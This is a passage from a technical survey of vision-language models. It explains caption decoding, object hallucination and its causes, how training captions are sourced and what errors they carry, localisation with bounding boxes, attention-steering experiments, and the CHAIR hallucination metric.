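This seems to contradict the failure of the untrained encoder in the experiment by Ge and colleagues, but that encoder was trained on only 8 billion tokens, while the main runs of Brown and colleagues correspond to between 56 billion and 1.1 trillion. A long enough run may make up for the lack of pretrained weights.

The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is harder to settle. Brown and colleagues estimate that encoder-free models need about three times the computation to match models with encoders on image questions and caption loss. They find this at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters and see no sign of encoder-free models catching up, although their largest budget, $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, lies beyond the predicted crossover. However, 70% of their training sequences contain only text, whereas Chen and colleagues count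 only the batches with images, so the budgets are not directly comparable. The two studies also use different kinds of language model. Developers have not settled the matter either. Brown and colleagues report that Inkling 2 Small, the successor to Inkling, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

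## How the text is generated and what captions the model learns from

With or without a vision encoder, a VLM writes its caption one token at a time. For the kitchen photograph, the language model receives the image tokens, followed by the tokens of a request such as "Describe this photo", and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program outside the network picks one and appends it, and the network runs again. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text, so a model learns how long a caption should be the same way it learns which words to use.

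The network processes the picture once and reuses the result for each word. In most VLMs, a position can attend only to earlier positions, and the image tokens come before the caption, so their keys and values don't change as the caption grows. The program stores these keys and values and computes only the new position at each step. Later words can still attend to different patches.

### Greedy choice, sampling and beam search

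Suppose the caption so far reads "A red kettle on a stove, next to", and the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "a", 0.40 to "two" and 0.15 to "some". Greedy decoding picks "a".

Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "two" comes up in 40% of runs. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how even the distribution is. The program divides the scores by $T$ before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

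$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities become 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06, and with $T = 2$ they become 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. As $T$ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A high temperature gives more varied captions, but it also raises the probability of the thousands of words at the bottom of the list, most of which have nothing to do with the photograph. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, removes these words by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.8$, "a" and "two" can still be sampled, but "some" cannot.

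Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial captions, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total probability. With two beams, it continues from both "a" and "two". Many nouns could follow "a", so even the most likely, "microwave", might have a probability of only 0.4, while "cups" after "two" might have 0.9. The totals are then 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 for "a microwave" and 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "two cups", so beam search writes "two cups" where greedy decoding writes "a microwave". If the language prior had pushed "microwave" up to 0.9, the total for "a microwave" would be 0.41 and beam search would write it too. Beam search finds more probable text, which is more faithful only to the extent that the model's probabilities reflect what is in the picture.

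The choice among these methods seems to have little effect on faithfulness. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, had three older models caption 500 photographs at a time from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. With LLaVA-1.5, 21.9% of greedy captions and 18.7% of beam-search captions mentioned at least one absent object, but each figure varied by about 2 points between samples of images. With MiniGPT-4 the figures were 20.3% and 20.0%. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMHal-Bench, a set of questions likely to cause hallucination, and found errors in 34% of answers with greedy decoding, 34% with beam search and 36% with nucleus sampling. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gap is about two answers. *AGIC* (2025) found that beam search raised scores for overlap with reference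 captions but tended to make captions less varied. A later section covers decoding methods designed to reduce hallucination, which change the probabilities themselves.

### How a wrong word affects the next ones

If the model writes "microwave" by mistake, it then treats the word like any other earlier word in the caption. During training, the earlier words always came from a reference caption, where a mention of a microwave usually meant that the photograph showed one. The model could lower its loss by relying on such mentions, so after "microwave" it may give a high probability to "with its door open", even though it would not have mentioned a door without the first mistake. It could also write "actually, there is no microwave", but this has a very low probability because reference captions hardly ever contain corrections.

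Researchers often call this the snowball effect. One piece of evidence is that errors tend to come late in a caption. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) examined 16,000 captions from an older model, InstructBLIP, in which people had marked the errors. Most of the errors were in the later parts, and the paper suggests snowballing as one possible cause. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for objects absent from the image in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. These captions typically mentioned an absent object only once, but more often repeated objects that were in the image.

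That second result counts against the simplest kind of snowballing, in which the model keeps mentioning the same invented detail, but it leaves open whether one invented detail leads to others, such as a plate inside the microwave. Late errors also fit a simpler explanation, that harder details tend to come later in captions. If snowballing were the main cause, errors should keep accumulating to the end, but they did not in half of the models Hu and colleagues tested. Snowballing probably happens, but the position of errors is weak evidence for how much it contributes.

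### What the next-token loss rewards

The training loss rewards a model for matching the reference caption, whether or not the image supports it. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) quotes a machine-written caption that describes some envelopes and adds that they are "likely for mailing purposes". A model trained on this caption gets a lower loss if it predicts that remark.

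A short calculation shows where this leads. Take all training photographs that look like the example kitchen, with a stove and no visible microwave, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of their captions mention a microwave anyway. If the model gives that mention a probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. With $q = 0.2$, a model that never mentions a microwave in such kitchens has a higher loss than one that mentions it a fifth of the time.

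How often the error appears in captions depends on the decoding method. Sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce it in 20% of captions. Greedy decoding would omit it if $q$ is below one half and include it every time if $q$ is above one half, so it can remove a teacher's occasional errors but would repeat a systematic one in every caption. Real models don't reach the minimum for every kind of image, and a mention can be worded in many ways, so the calculation shows only the direction in which training pushes the model.

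A true statement in a caption can also teach the model to make up details if it describes something missing from the image tokens. For example, a human annotator may be able to read the word TEA on the cup even though the image tokens don't capture it. Training on the annotator's caption then teaches the model to guess what is printed on cups.

### Web text and human descriptions

The largest source of captions is alt-text, which website authors attach to images for screen readers and search engines. Developers collect it by crawling web pages and filtering the results. Conceptual 12M has about 12 million image-text pairs, and LAION-5B has more than 5 billion. Alt-text is easy to collect in bulk, but website authors write it to suit the page. A shop might label the kitchen photograph "Retro kettle, free delivery", leaving out the stove and the cups. In *CycleCap*, Krestenitis, Tzelepis and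 colleagues (2026) consider such short, noisy texts a key reason why models struggle with detailed description.

Human annotators write descriptions of what is actually in the image, at a much higher cost. The best-known collections differ enormously in length.

| Collection | Images | Typical length | How people made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (2014 training set) | about 83,000 | 11 tokens | Crowdworkers wrote five separate one-sentence captions per image |
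| DOCCI | about 15,000 | 122 words | Annotators described photographs that one researcher had taken |
| ImageInWords (IIW) | about 9,000 | about 217 words | Several annotators in turn revised and extended a draft |
| Densely Captioned Images (DCI) | about 7,800 | over 1,000 words | Annotators described outlined regions as well as the whole image |
| PixMo-Cap | about 712,000 | about 196 words | Annotators described images aloud, and a language model edited the transcripts |

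COCO captions are short because they mention only what stands out. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, counted objects of 80 common types and found that a COCO caption mentions 43% of those in the image. PixMo-Cap gets longer descriptions by letting people speak. According to *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators independently describe each image aloud, and a language model then combines and rewrites what they said. Even a human dataset may therefore contain a model's wording and, occasionally, its errors.

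### Captions written by other models

Early machine-written captions often came from models that had not received the image. For the LLaVA-158K dataset, text-only GPT-4 wrote instructions and answers from human captions and object coordinates. FuseCap used ChatGPT to merge an existing caption with the outputs of object detectors and other vision models. VLMs now do most of this work, which researchers call recaptioning. ShareGPT4V started with GPT-4V captions for roughly 90,000 images. The better-known version, with 1.2 million captions, includes captions from a second model trained on that first batch.

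In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often such captions are wrong. They used a model to split the first 64 words of each caption into claims, then had two judge models check every claim against the image. The table shows their results for 4,494 images from Conceptual 12M.

| Captions | Mean length in words | Claims in the first 64 words | Unsupported (Qwen judge) | Unsupported (Gemma judge) |
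|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelProse | about 90 | 12.6 | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | about 70 | 10.8 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, short captions | about 12 | 6.4 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5, plain request for detail | 328 | 11.3 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5, instructions by Oh and colleagues | 187 | 15.2 | 3.0% | 6.6% |

For Recap-DataComp, another widely used set with different images, the rate of unsupported claims was 17.7% with the Qwen judge and 21.9% with the Gemma judge. The 2026 captioner does much better than the older ones, but a low rate per claim can still leave many captions with an error. With 15.2 claims per caption and a 3.0% error rate, its captions average about one unsupported claim for every two captions, or one per caption at the Gemma judge's rate.

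These figures probably understate the errors in the longest captions, because only the first 64 words count. In captions of 187 or 328 words, most of the text comes later, where Hu and colleagues found more contradictions. The Qwen judge also comes from the same family as the Qwen captioners, and it was the more lenient of the two judges on every set. In a small check, human annotators ranked three of the sets with longer captions in the same order as the judge models. They rejected the claim in 6 of 39 judgements on PixelProse, 2 of 47 on LLaVA-NeXT and none of 111 on the captions by Oh and colleagues, although they were unsure in 22 of the 111. For the short Qwen3-VL captions, they rejected the claim in 1 of 20 judgements, too few to confirm or contradict the judge models' low rates.

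A stricter measure is the share of captions with no errors. In a manual check of 200 machine-written captions of satellite images, *FarSLIP* (2025) found no mistakes in 88% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones. The most common mistakes were wrong counts.

### Whether errors pass from teacher to student

Hirota and colleagues tested this directly by training four copies of BLIP, an older captioning model, each on a different set of captions for COCO images. Each copy then described new images. The last two columns give the share of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the image.

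| Training captions | Mean length in tokens | In the training captions | In the student's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 11.3 | 0% | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 20.7% | 21.5% |

The students rank in the same order as their training data, and each makes somewhat more errors than its training captions contain. The zero for COCO probably comes from the metric, which counts an object as present if COCO's own captions mention it. The ShareGPT4V student also reproduced a gender difference in its training captions, which mention many objects at different rates depending on whether the image shows a man or a woman. The average gap was 24.9 percentage points in the training captions and 30.5 in the student's. The students copied the length of their training captions too, which weakens the case that they inherited the errors.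 The ShareGPT4V student wrote about 154 tokens per caption and the COCO student about 11, so the ShareGPT4V student had far more opportunities to make its own mistakes.

A better test reduces the errors while keeping the length about the same. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cleaned LLaVA-158K by asking several VLMs about each statement and removing statements that disagreed with their answers. The share of sentences that named an absent object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%, while the average length fell only from 96 to 88 words. MiniGPT-4 named absent objects in 35.0% of its sentences after training on the original text and 19.6% after training on the cleaned text. For mPLUG-Owl, the share fell from 32.6% to 22.2%. Removing about 70% of the errors from the data therefore removed 44% of the errors in MiniGPT-4 and 32% in mPLUG-Owl. Both models are old, and automatic tools supplied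 the labels for the training data. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that models inherit errors from their training text, though they also show that many errors have other causes.

Accurate captions can cause errors too. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human descriptions in DOCCI, and human raters found that 33% of the model's claims were false. The figure was 19% when the model was trained on Gemini's descriptions of the same images. The human descriptions were longer and contained slightly more details that the model could not make out, such as the exact number of limousines under a monorail track.

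Yanuka and colleagues tried to remove such details. They asked the untrained model a question about each fact in a description several times. If more than 20% of its answers were wrong, a language model deleted the fact or made it vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". Training on the edited human descriptions cut the rate of false claims from 33% to 17%, but the trained model's captions were half as long and covered 32% of the reference content, down from 48%. These figures are rough because the raters saw only 20 images per model.

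A control experiment by Yanuka and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation. When they trained the model on descriptions with details removed at random, its rate of false claims was 34.7% by an automatic check, compared with 33.7% when they removed the details the model had failed on and 47.2% when they used the original descriptions. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on less detailed text, and only a little from choosing which details to remove.

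Another drawback of copying a teacher, Huang and colleagues argue, is that the student picks up the teacher's narrative style more readily than its visual ability. PixelProse is an extreme example of a style worth avoiding. Its prompts dictated the opening words, and every caption in the sample that Oh and colleagues examined began with a stock phrase such as "This image displays".

### The stages of training in Qwen3-VL

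Developers usually combine all these kinds of text in stages. The first stage for Qwen3-VL, a recent model with a published recipe, aligns image and text by training only the connector on captions, text about recognisable things and examples of reading text in images. The language model can already write and the encoder already produces useful vectors, so the connector only has to learn to translate between them.

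Joint pretraining then trains every part of the network. Qwen3-VL uses about a trillion tokens with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, another trillion with sequences four times as long, and a final 100 billion with sequences of up to 262,144 tokens for long documents and videos. The data mixes captions with web pages, questions about images, boxes and points that mark objects, and plain text. The plain text keeps the language model from losing its earlier abilities. To balance long and short examples, Qwen3-VL uses a square-root weighting, so an example four times as long counts about twice as much. This is a compromise, because a long document would outweigh many captions if every token counted equally, while weighting every example equally would make a word in a short caption count far more than a word in a long one.

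Most of the captions for this stage are recaptioned web data. A version of the previous model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, trained for the task, received each image with its original web text and wrote a more detailed description. The web text can supply a name that the image alone would not reveal, such as that of a little-known building. It can also introduce claims the image does not support, because the captioner may copy them. For 6 million captions of scientific diagrams, Qwen also had other models check the text. Qwen3-VL learns to predict any errors that remain in the recaptioned data, so the evidence on inherited errors also applies here, where the captioner is the model's own predecessor.

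Instruction tuning then teaches the model, which has so far mainly learned to continue text, to respond to requests. It learns, for example, that "Describe this photo in one sentence" and "Describe everything you can see" call for different captions. This stage uses only about 1.2 million examples, a third of them without images. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so the quality of the example answers matters as much as before. Qwen's developers filtered the answers with rules against repetition and incompleteness, and with models that scored, among other things, whether an answer interpreted the image correctly. For the variant that writes out its reasoning, they also discarded mathematics problems that a language model could solve without the picture, because these would have rewarded the model for ignoring the image.

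In the next stage, called distillation, smaller models learn from a stronger teacher model. They first train on the teacher's answers, then write their own and adjust their token probabilities towards the teacher's. Qwen uses only text for this stage and reports better reasoning on tasks with images as well. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers instead of comparing each token with a reference.

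## Tying phrases to regions of the image

The boxes and points in Qwen3-VL's training data teach the model to state where a thing is as well as what it is. A location also makes a caption easier to check. If "red kettle" comes with a box, a reader can look at that part of the kitchen photograph and see whether it shows a kettle.

### How a model outputs a location

The simplest method needs no new parts. The model writes the coordinates of a box as ordinary text, because its training captions contained coordinates in the same format. Qwen3-VL's coordinates run from 0 to 1000 along each side of the picture, whatever its size. Using them, an annotated sentence for the kitchen photograph could read:

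> A red kettle [400, 300, 600, 550] is on a stove [250, 500, 700, 950], next to two white cups [740, 430, 820, 540] [850, 430, 930, 540].

The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box, with heights measured from the top of the picture. They are relative to the image's size, so in a photograph 1,344 pixels wide, the kettle extends from about pixel 538 to pixel 806. Qwen adopted this relative scale to make the model less sensitive to the size and shape of the image.

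Some models use special location tokens instead of writing out four numbers for each box. The developers divide the image into a fixed grid and add one vocabulary entry per cell, so two tokens for opposite corners define a box. This takes fewer tokens, but the grid limits the precision. With a 32 by 32 grid, each cell of an image 1,344 pixels wide is 42 pixels wide.

A point needs only one pair of numbers, such as [500, 425] for the middle of the kettle. Points are convenient for counting, since the model can put one on each cup. A mask can follow the kettle's spout and handle, while a box also includes some of the wall behind them. A mask takes too many numbers to write out, so models that produce masks usually have an extra decoder. In LISA (2023), the language model writes a token reserved for masks, and the decoder combines the vector at that position with image features to mark each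 pixel as inside or outside.

When a model is trained to write coordinates as text, the next-token loss does not account for how far a wrong number is from the correct one. Suppose the model writes numbers digit by digit and the correct edge is at 400. The answer 399 is off by one unit but gets all three digits wrong, while 490 is off by 90 but gets two digits right. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a rule can score the finished box. Qwen3-VL's last training stage includes localisation tasks scored by such rules.

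### Intersection over union

The usual score for a box is its intersection over union (IoU) with a reference box. It divides the area that the two boxes share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the kettle's box above is the reference and a model outputs [440, 320, 640, 570], the output has the right size but is 40 units too far right and 20 too low. Each box has an area of 200 × 250 = 50,000. They overlap in an area of 160 × 230 = 36,800 and together cover 100,000 − 36,800 = 63,200, so the IoU is 36,800 / 63,200, or about 0.58.

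The same shift lowers the IoU much more for a small object. If the box for the first cup is off by 40 and 20 units, the shared area is 3,600, the combined area is 14,000 and the IoU is 0.26.

Benchmarks often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which would accept the kettle and reject the cup. Some report results at several thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark for locating errors in captions. On RefCOCO and two related test sets, where each phrase describes one object, Qwen reports an average of 91.9 for the largest Qwen3-VL model and 85.6 for the 2-billion-parameter one. The training data included examples from the same three collections, so these scores may be somewhat inflated. On ODinW-13, a model has to find every object of every listed category, which is evidently much harder, and the largest model scored 48.6 out of 100.

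### From phrase localisation to region description

The early task was phrase localisation, in which a system receives a photograph and its caption and returns a box for each phrase. Its standard dataset, Flickr30k Entities (2015), added about 276,000 hand-drawn boxes to the captions of roughly 32,000 photographs. It also linked phrases from different captions that refer to the same thing, such as "a man" and "a cyclist". DenseCap (2016) introduced dense captioning, in which the system itself finds the regions and writes a short phrase for each. For the kitchen it might output "red kettle", "white cup" and "stove top", each with a box, but no sentence connecting them.

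Grounded captioning combines the two tasks by including locations in a running description, as in the annotated kitchen sentence. Training a model for it takes many boxes, and human annotators can draw only a limited number. The Qwen team therefore supplemented public datasets with boxes from a synthetic pipeline. The earlier model Qwen2.5-VL lists candidate objects in unlabelled images, then that model and a separate object detector locate them, and a quality check removes doubtful boxes. For points, the team combined human annotations from the PixMo collection, points derived from existing boxes and masks, and synthetic points on fine details.

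In region description, the user marks a region of the image and the model describes only what is there. Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Describe Anything* why this is difficult for small objects. If a model encodes the whole image and then picks out the features for one cup, the encoder may already have lost the print on the cup. Cropping the image to the cup makes the print legible but removes the surroundings that help the model recognise the object.

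Their model, from NVIDIA and two University of California campuses, uses both views. It receives the full image and an enlarged crop, each with a mask of the region. The crop includes a margin. With a threefold expansion, a cup of 108 by 148 pixels gets a crop of about 323 by 444 pixels. One encoder processes the full image into features $\mathbf{z}$. A second encoder processes the crop, and in each of its layers the crop's vectors $\mathbf{h}$ collect information from the full image:

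$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \tanh(\gamma)\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{z})$$

The learned number $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the added connection has no effect at first and training introduces it gradually. The language model receives only the crop's vectors, which already contain context, so the extra view doesn't lengthen its input.

Detailed descriptions of single regions were scarce, so Lian and colleagues started from segmentation datasets in which people had outlined objects and named them. A VLM expanded each name into a full description of the outlined region. The new model then learned to write these descriptions without the names, which is harder than the VLM's task because it has to identify the objects itself. DenseWorld-1M, another dataset from 2025, has captions for whole images. Its pipeline finds masks, has a model describe each object, and merges the descriptions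 into one caption linked to the masks.

### Whether localisation makes captions more faithful

Training a model to locate objects could plausibly reduce hallucination. A model can often get a low captioning loss by recognising the general type of scene, but to draw a box around a kettle it has to find the kettle. Practice at this might give it a more detailed representation of the image, and a model that has to locate everything it mentions might avoid mentioning things it cannot locate. Several developers reported that localisation training reduced hallucination. Geigle and colleagues objected that the evidence came mostly from yes-or-no questions about objects, and from COCO images, which most models had already trained on.

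Researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without two localisation tasks, grounded captioning and matching phrases to boxes, then had them write ordinary captions of about ten words. The table gives results for 5,386 images from Objects365, a dataset that has 365 annotated object types and was not in the models' training data. "Absent" is the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and coverage is the percentage of annotated objects that the caption mentions. In the columns marked "boxes", the models with localisation training also had to write a box for each object.

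| Language model | Absent, no localisation training | Absent, with training | Absent, with training and boxes | Coverage, with training | Coverage, with training and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 24.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 28.8 | 25.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4 | 12.6 | 11.5 | 26.3 | 22.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, resampler | 15.8 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 22.5 |

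Training improved Llama-3 by two points on this measure but made it slightly worse on a second, the share of statements that a checking model accepted. The other changes were smaller and went in both directions. Better localisation did not bring better captions either. When Vicuna was trained on grounded captions as well as on matching phrases to boxes, its share of correct boxes on RefCOCO rose from 62% to 74%, but the rate of absent objects fell only from 12.85% to 12.60%. Requiring boxes in the caption reduced errors a little in most cases, but coverage fell by about three points.

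Three examples show why boxes prevent so few errors. In a caption for a painting of a vase and oranges, a model invented a woman and drew a box for her. In another caption, it wrote "two elephants" and correctly placed the second box around an animal, but that animal was a rhinoceros. In the third, the box correctly contained an apple, but the caption wrongly called it peeled. Better boxes would not have corrected the last two errors, because the boxes were already accurate and the mistakes were in the wording. The model probably drew a box for the woman because, in grounded training captions, a box follows the name of an object. Once it had written "woman", coordinates were the likely next tokens whether or not the painting contained one.

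These models were small by current standards and used images shrunk to 224 pixels. Geigle and colleagues could not rule out that localisation training would help at a larger scale.

### Boxes and the evidence behind a word

A box is another output of the model and may have little to do with how the model chose the word. A model could write "kettle" because the picture shows a stove, then search for the most kettle-like object and box it correctly, even though the kettle's pixels played no part in the choice of the word.

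*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) tests whether models look at the right pixels for the words of a caption. The benchmark has 1,000 images with 31,433 masks for 3,011 concepts, including objects, colours, materials, actions and spatial relations. Existing datasets supplied 18,038 of the masks. For the rest, several automatic tools proposed masks and three VLMs voted on them. People rated a sample of 500 voting decisions, and 83% of their ratings were favourable.

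Every model receives the same caption for an image, which mentions all the annotated concepts, so that a model cannot score well by mentioning only easy ones. For each concept, such as "kettle", the test averages the attention from that word to each image token over all layers and attention heads, which gives a heat map to compare with the concept's mask. (Heads are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values.) Pointing accuracy is the share of maps whose highest point lies inside the mask. Average precision (AP) measures how highly the pixels in the mask rank when all pixels are sorted by attention.

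Among 26 models with public weights, the best AP was 31.2, from InternVL3.5-14B, and the best pointing accuracy was 38.7%, from InternVL3.5-38B. Random maps score about 6 on both measures. Even for InternVL3.5-38B, the point with the most attention was outside the correct region for about 61% of concepts. Textures, materials and shapes were hardest, with a best AP of 19.3. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-VL scored 28.3 with 4 billion parameters, 26.3 with 8 billion and 28.8 with 32 billion.

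Part of the low score comes from the fixed captions. When eight of the models wrote their own captions, average pointing accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.8%, probably because models tend to mention what they recognise easily. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested three models after extra training for localisation or visual reasoning. AP rose by only 0.2 points in each case, and pointing accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4. These results extend the doubts raised by Geigle and colleagues to newer models, although they measure attention rather than errors in captions. Across 16 models, those with higher AP tended to score better on hallucination benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.70. Generally stronger models might do better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that attending to the right region prevents errors.

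Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, that a model can attend to a region without using it. They chose attention over two other ways of making heat maps because its maps matched the masks best, but this is not evidence that attention reflects what caused the word. Some of the masks, especially those for colours and edges, came from the attention maps of other VLMs, which may favour attention in the comparison.

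### Steering which region a model describes

To find out whether attention matters, researchers can change it and see whether the text changes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers of 32 heads, 1,152 in total. They showed it comic strips with six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

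where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head puts on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. The 100 heads with the highest scores were mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model narrated a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

Gandikota and Bau then forced the image attention of the 100 heads onto one panel and asked for the main event of the strip. A judge model matched the answer to the chosen panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Doing the same with random other heads gave 14.6%, and changing all heads produced gibberish. When they switched panels in the middle of a description, the model kept numbering the panels "1, 2, 3" in the usual order but described whichever panel the heads were forced onto.

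The method also works on photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed the heads to the box of one object in a COCO image and asked what was there, the model named that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. The rate was 80.3% for large objects and 61.7% for small ones. A later paper, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), selected heads by their effect on the answer instead of their attention pattern. It found 32 heads, 23 of which were among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had selected. Replacing the queries of these 32 heads with queries from another run switched the answer to a different target 74% of the time. The same replacement in 32 randomly chosen heads from those layers never switched the answer.

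VIGOR averages attention over all heads, but in Qwen3-VL-8B more than nine in ten heads are outside the group that follows the description. The averaged map can therefore score poorly even when a small group of heads attends to the right region. VIGOR's results by layer fit this, since AP peaks in the middle-to-late layers and drops sharply near the end.

Steering shows that these heads help determine which region the model describes, but not that the description will be correct. Gandikota and Bau leave open whether the same heads contribute to hallucination, and a later section discusses attention as a possible cause.

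Not every model has such heads. Steering reached 63% to 69% in Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5 and InternVL3.5, but only 39% in LLaVA-1.5 and 8% in Bunny-3B. In the models where it worked, the vision encoder had been trained together with the language model, while in the others it was kept frozen. Bunny and Ovis differ this much even though they start from the same SigLIP encoder. The models differ in other ways too, so Gandikota and Bau offer joint training only as a hypothesis for why steering worked. Geigle and colleagues, who reported the earlier negative result, built their models much like LLaVA-1.5, from a CLIP encoder and a small connector. If the hypothesis is right, localisation training might do more for a model whose encoder can adapt to it.

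## Counting objects that are not in the picture

The usual way to score a caption is to compare it with reference captions of the same image. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference. CIDEr also measures overlap in wording but gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. SPICE breaks the caption and the references into objects, attributes and relations, then compares those.

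A caption can score well on these measures and still mention something that isn't in the picture. Suppose the reference for the kitchen photograph is "a red kettle on a stove next to two white cups". The caption "a red kettle on a stove next to a microwave" has ten words, and eight of them match the reference. "There is a kettle on the stove" has seven words, and four match. BLEU computed on single words therefore gives 0.80 to the caption with the invented microwave and 0.57 to the faithful one. BLEU's penalty for short captions would widen the gap.

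Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. One model described her as sitting on a bench, which isn't in the picture, and its caption got a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another model's caption was only "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and got 0.54.

CLIPScore measures how similar CLIP's vector for the caption is to its vector for the image, so it needs no reference captions. But Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALOHa* that it gives one number for the whole caption, so it cannot show which object is wrong.

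### CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to count invented objects directly. It covers the 80 types of object that annotators outlined in COCO images. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately, so "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.

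The program then counts each object as present in the image if COCO's outlines include it or if one of the human captions mentions it. It uses both sources because each misses some objects. COCO has outlines for dining tables but not for coffee tables, although people call both "table", and people leave many visible objects out of their captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, CHAIR counted more hallucinations, and most of the extra ones were errors in the metric.

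CHAIR has two versions, one for object mentions and one for whole captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The table applies them to three captions of the kitchen photograph. COCO has a category for ovens, which here includes stoves, but none for kettles.

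| Caption | COCO objects mentioned | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| "A red kettle on a stove" | oven | none |
| "Two cups next to a stove and a microwave" | cup, oven, microwave | microwave |
| "A blue kettle next to three cups" | cup | none |

One of the five mentions is invented, so CHAIRi is 20%. One of the three captions contains an invented object, so CHAIRs is 33%. The third caption gets both the colour and the number wrong, but CHAIR counts neither error.

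### What the 2018 comparison found

Rohrbach and colleagues compared pre-VLM captioners. They trained most of them twice, first with the ordinary next-token loss and then with reinforcement learning that directly raised the CIDEr score.

| Model | How it uses the image | CIDEr, next-token loss | CHAIRs, next-token loss | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIRs, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
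| LRCN | One vector, at every word | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | One vector, once at the start | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | Attention over a grid | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | Attention over a grid | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | Attention over detected boxes | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | Detected objects | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

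Among models trained with the next-token loss, those with higher CIDEr scores mostly invented fewer objects. Neural Baby Talk was an exception. It invented the fewest objects but had a lower CIDEr score than two of the others. Training on CIDEr weakened the relationship further. All five models' CIDEr scores rose, but three of the models invented objects in more of their captions. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalises invented objects too little, so a model can gain more from guessing likely words than it loses from wrong guesses.

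For individual captions, CIDEr scores had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.26 with the absence of invented objects, depending on the model. SPICE did slightly better, at 0.22 to 0.32. When people rated captions from five models for 500 images, adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with their ratings from 0.28 to 0.32.

To find out where invented objects come from, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models, one to predict objects from the image alone and one to predict each word from the preceding words alone. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork in the image. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", while the image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The error therefore more likely came from learned word patterns than from misreading the image.

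They then simplified TopDown step by step. Replacing attention with a plain average over the grid raised CHAIRs from 10.8% to 14.2%, and removing the grid raised it to 25.7%. The versions that invented more objects also made errors that the language model ranked higher. This is a correlation across a few versions of one old model, but it fits the idea that a captioner relies more on its language prior when it gets less from the image.

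### POPE and its yes/no questions

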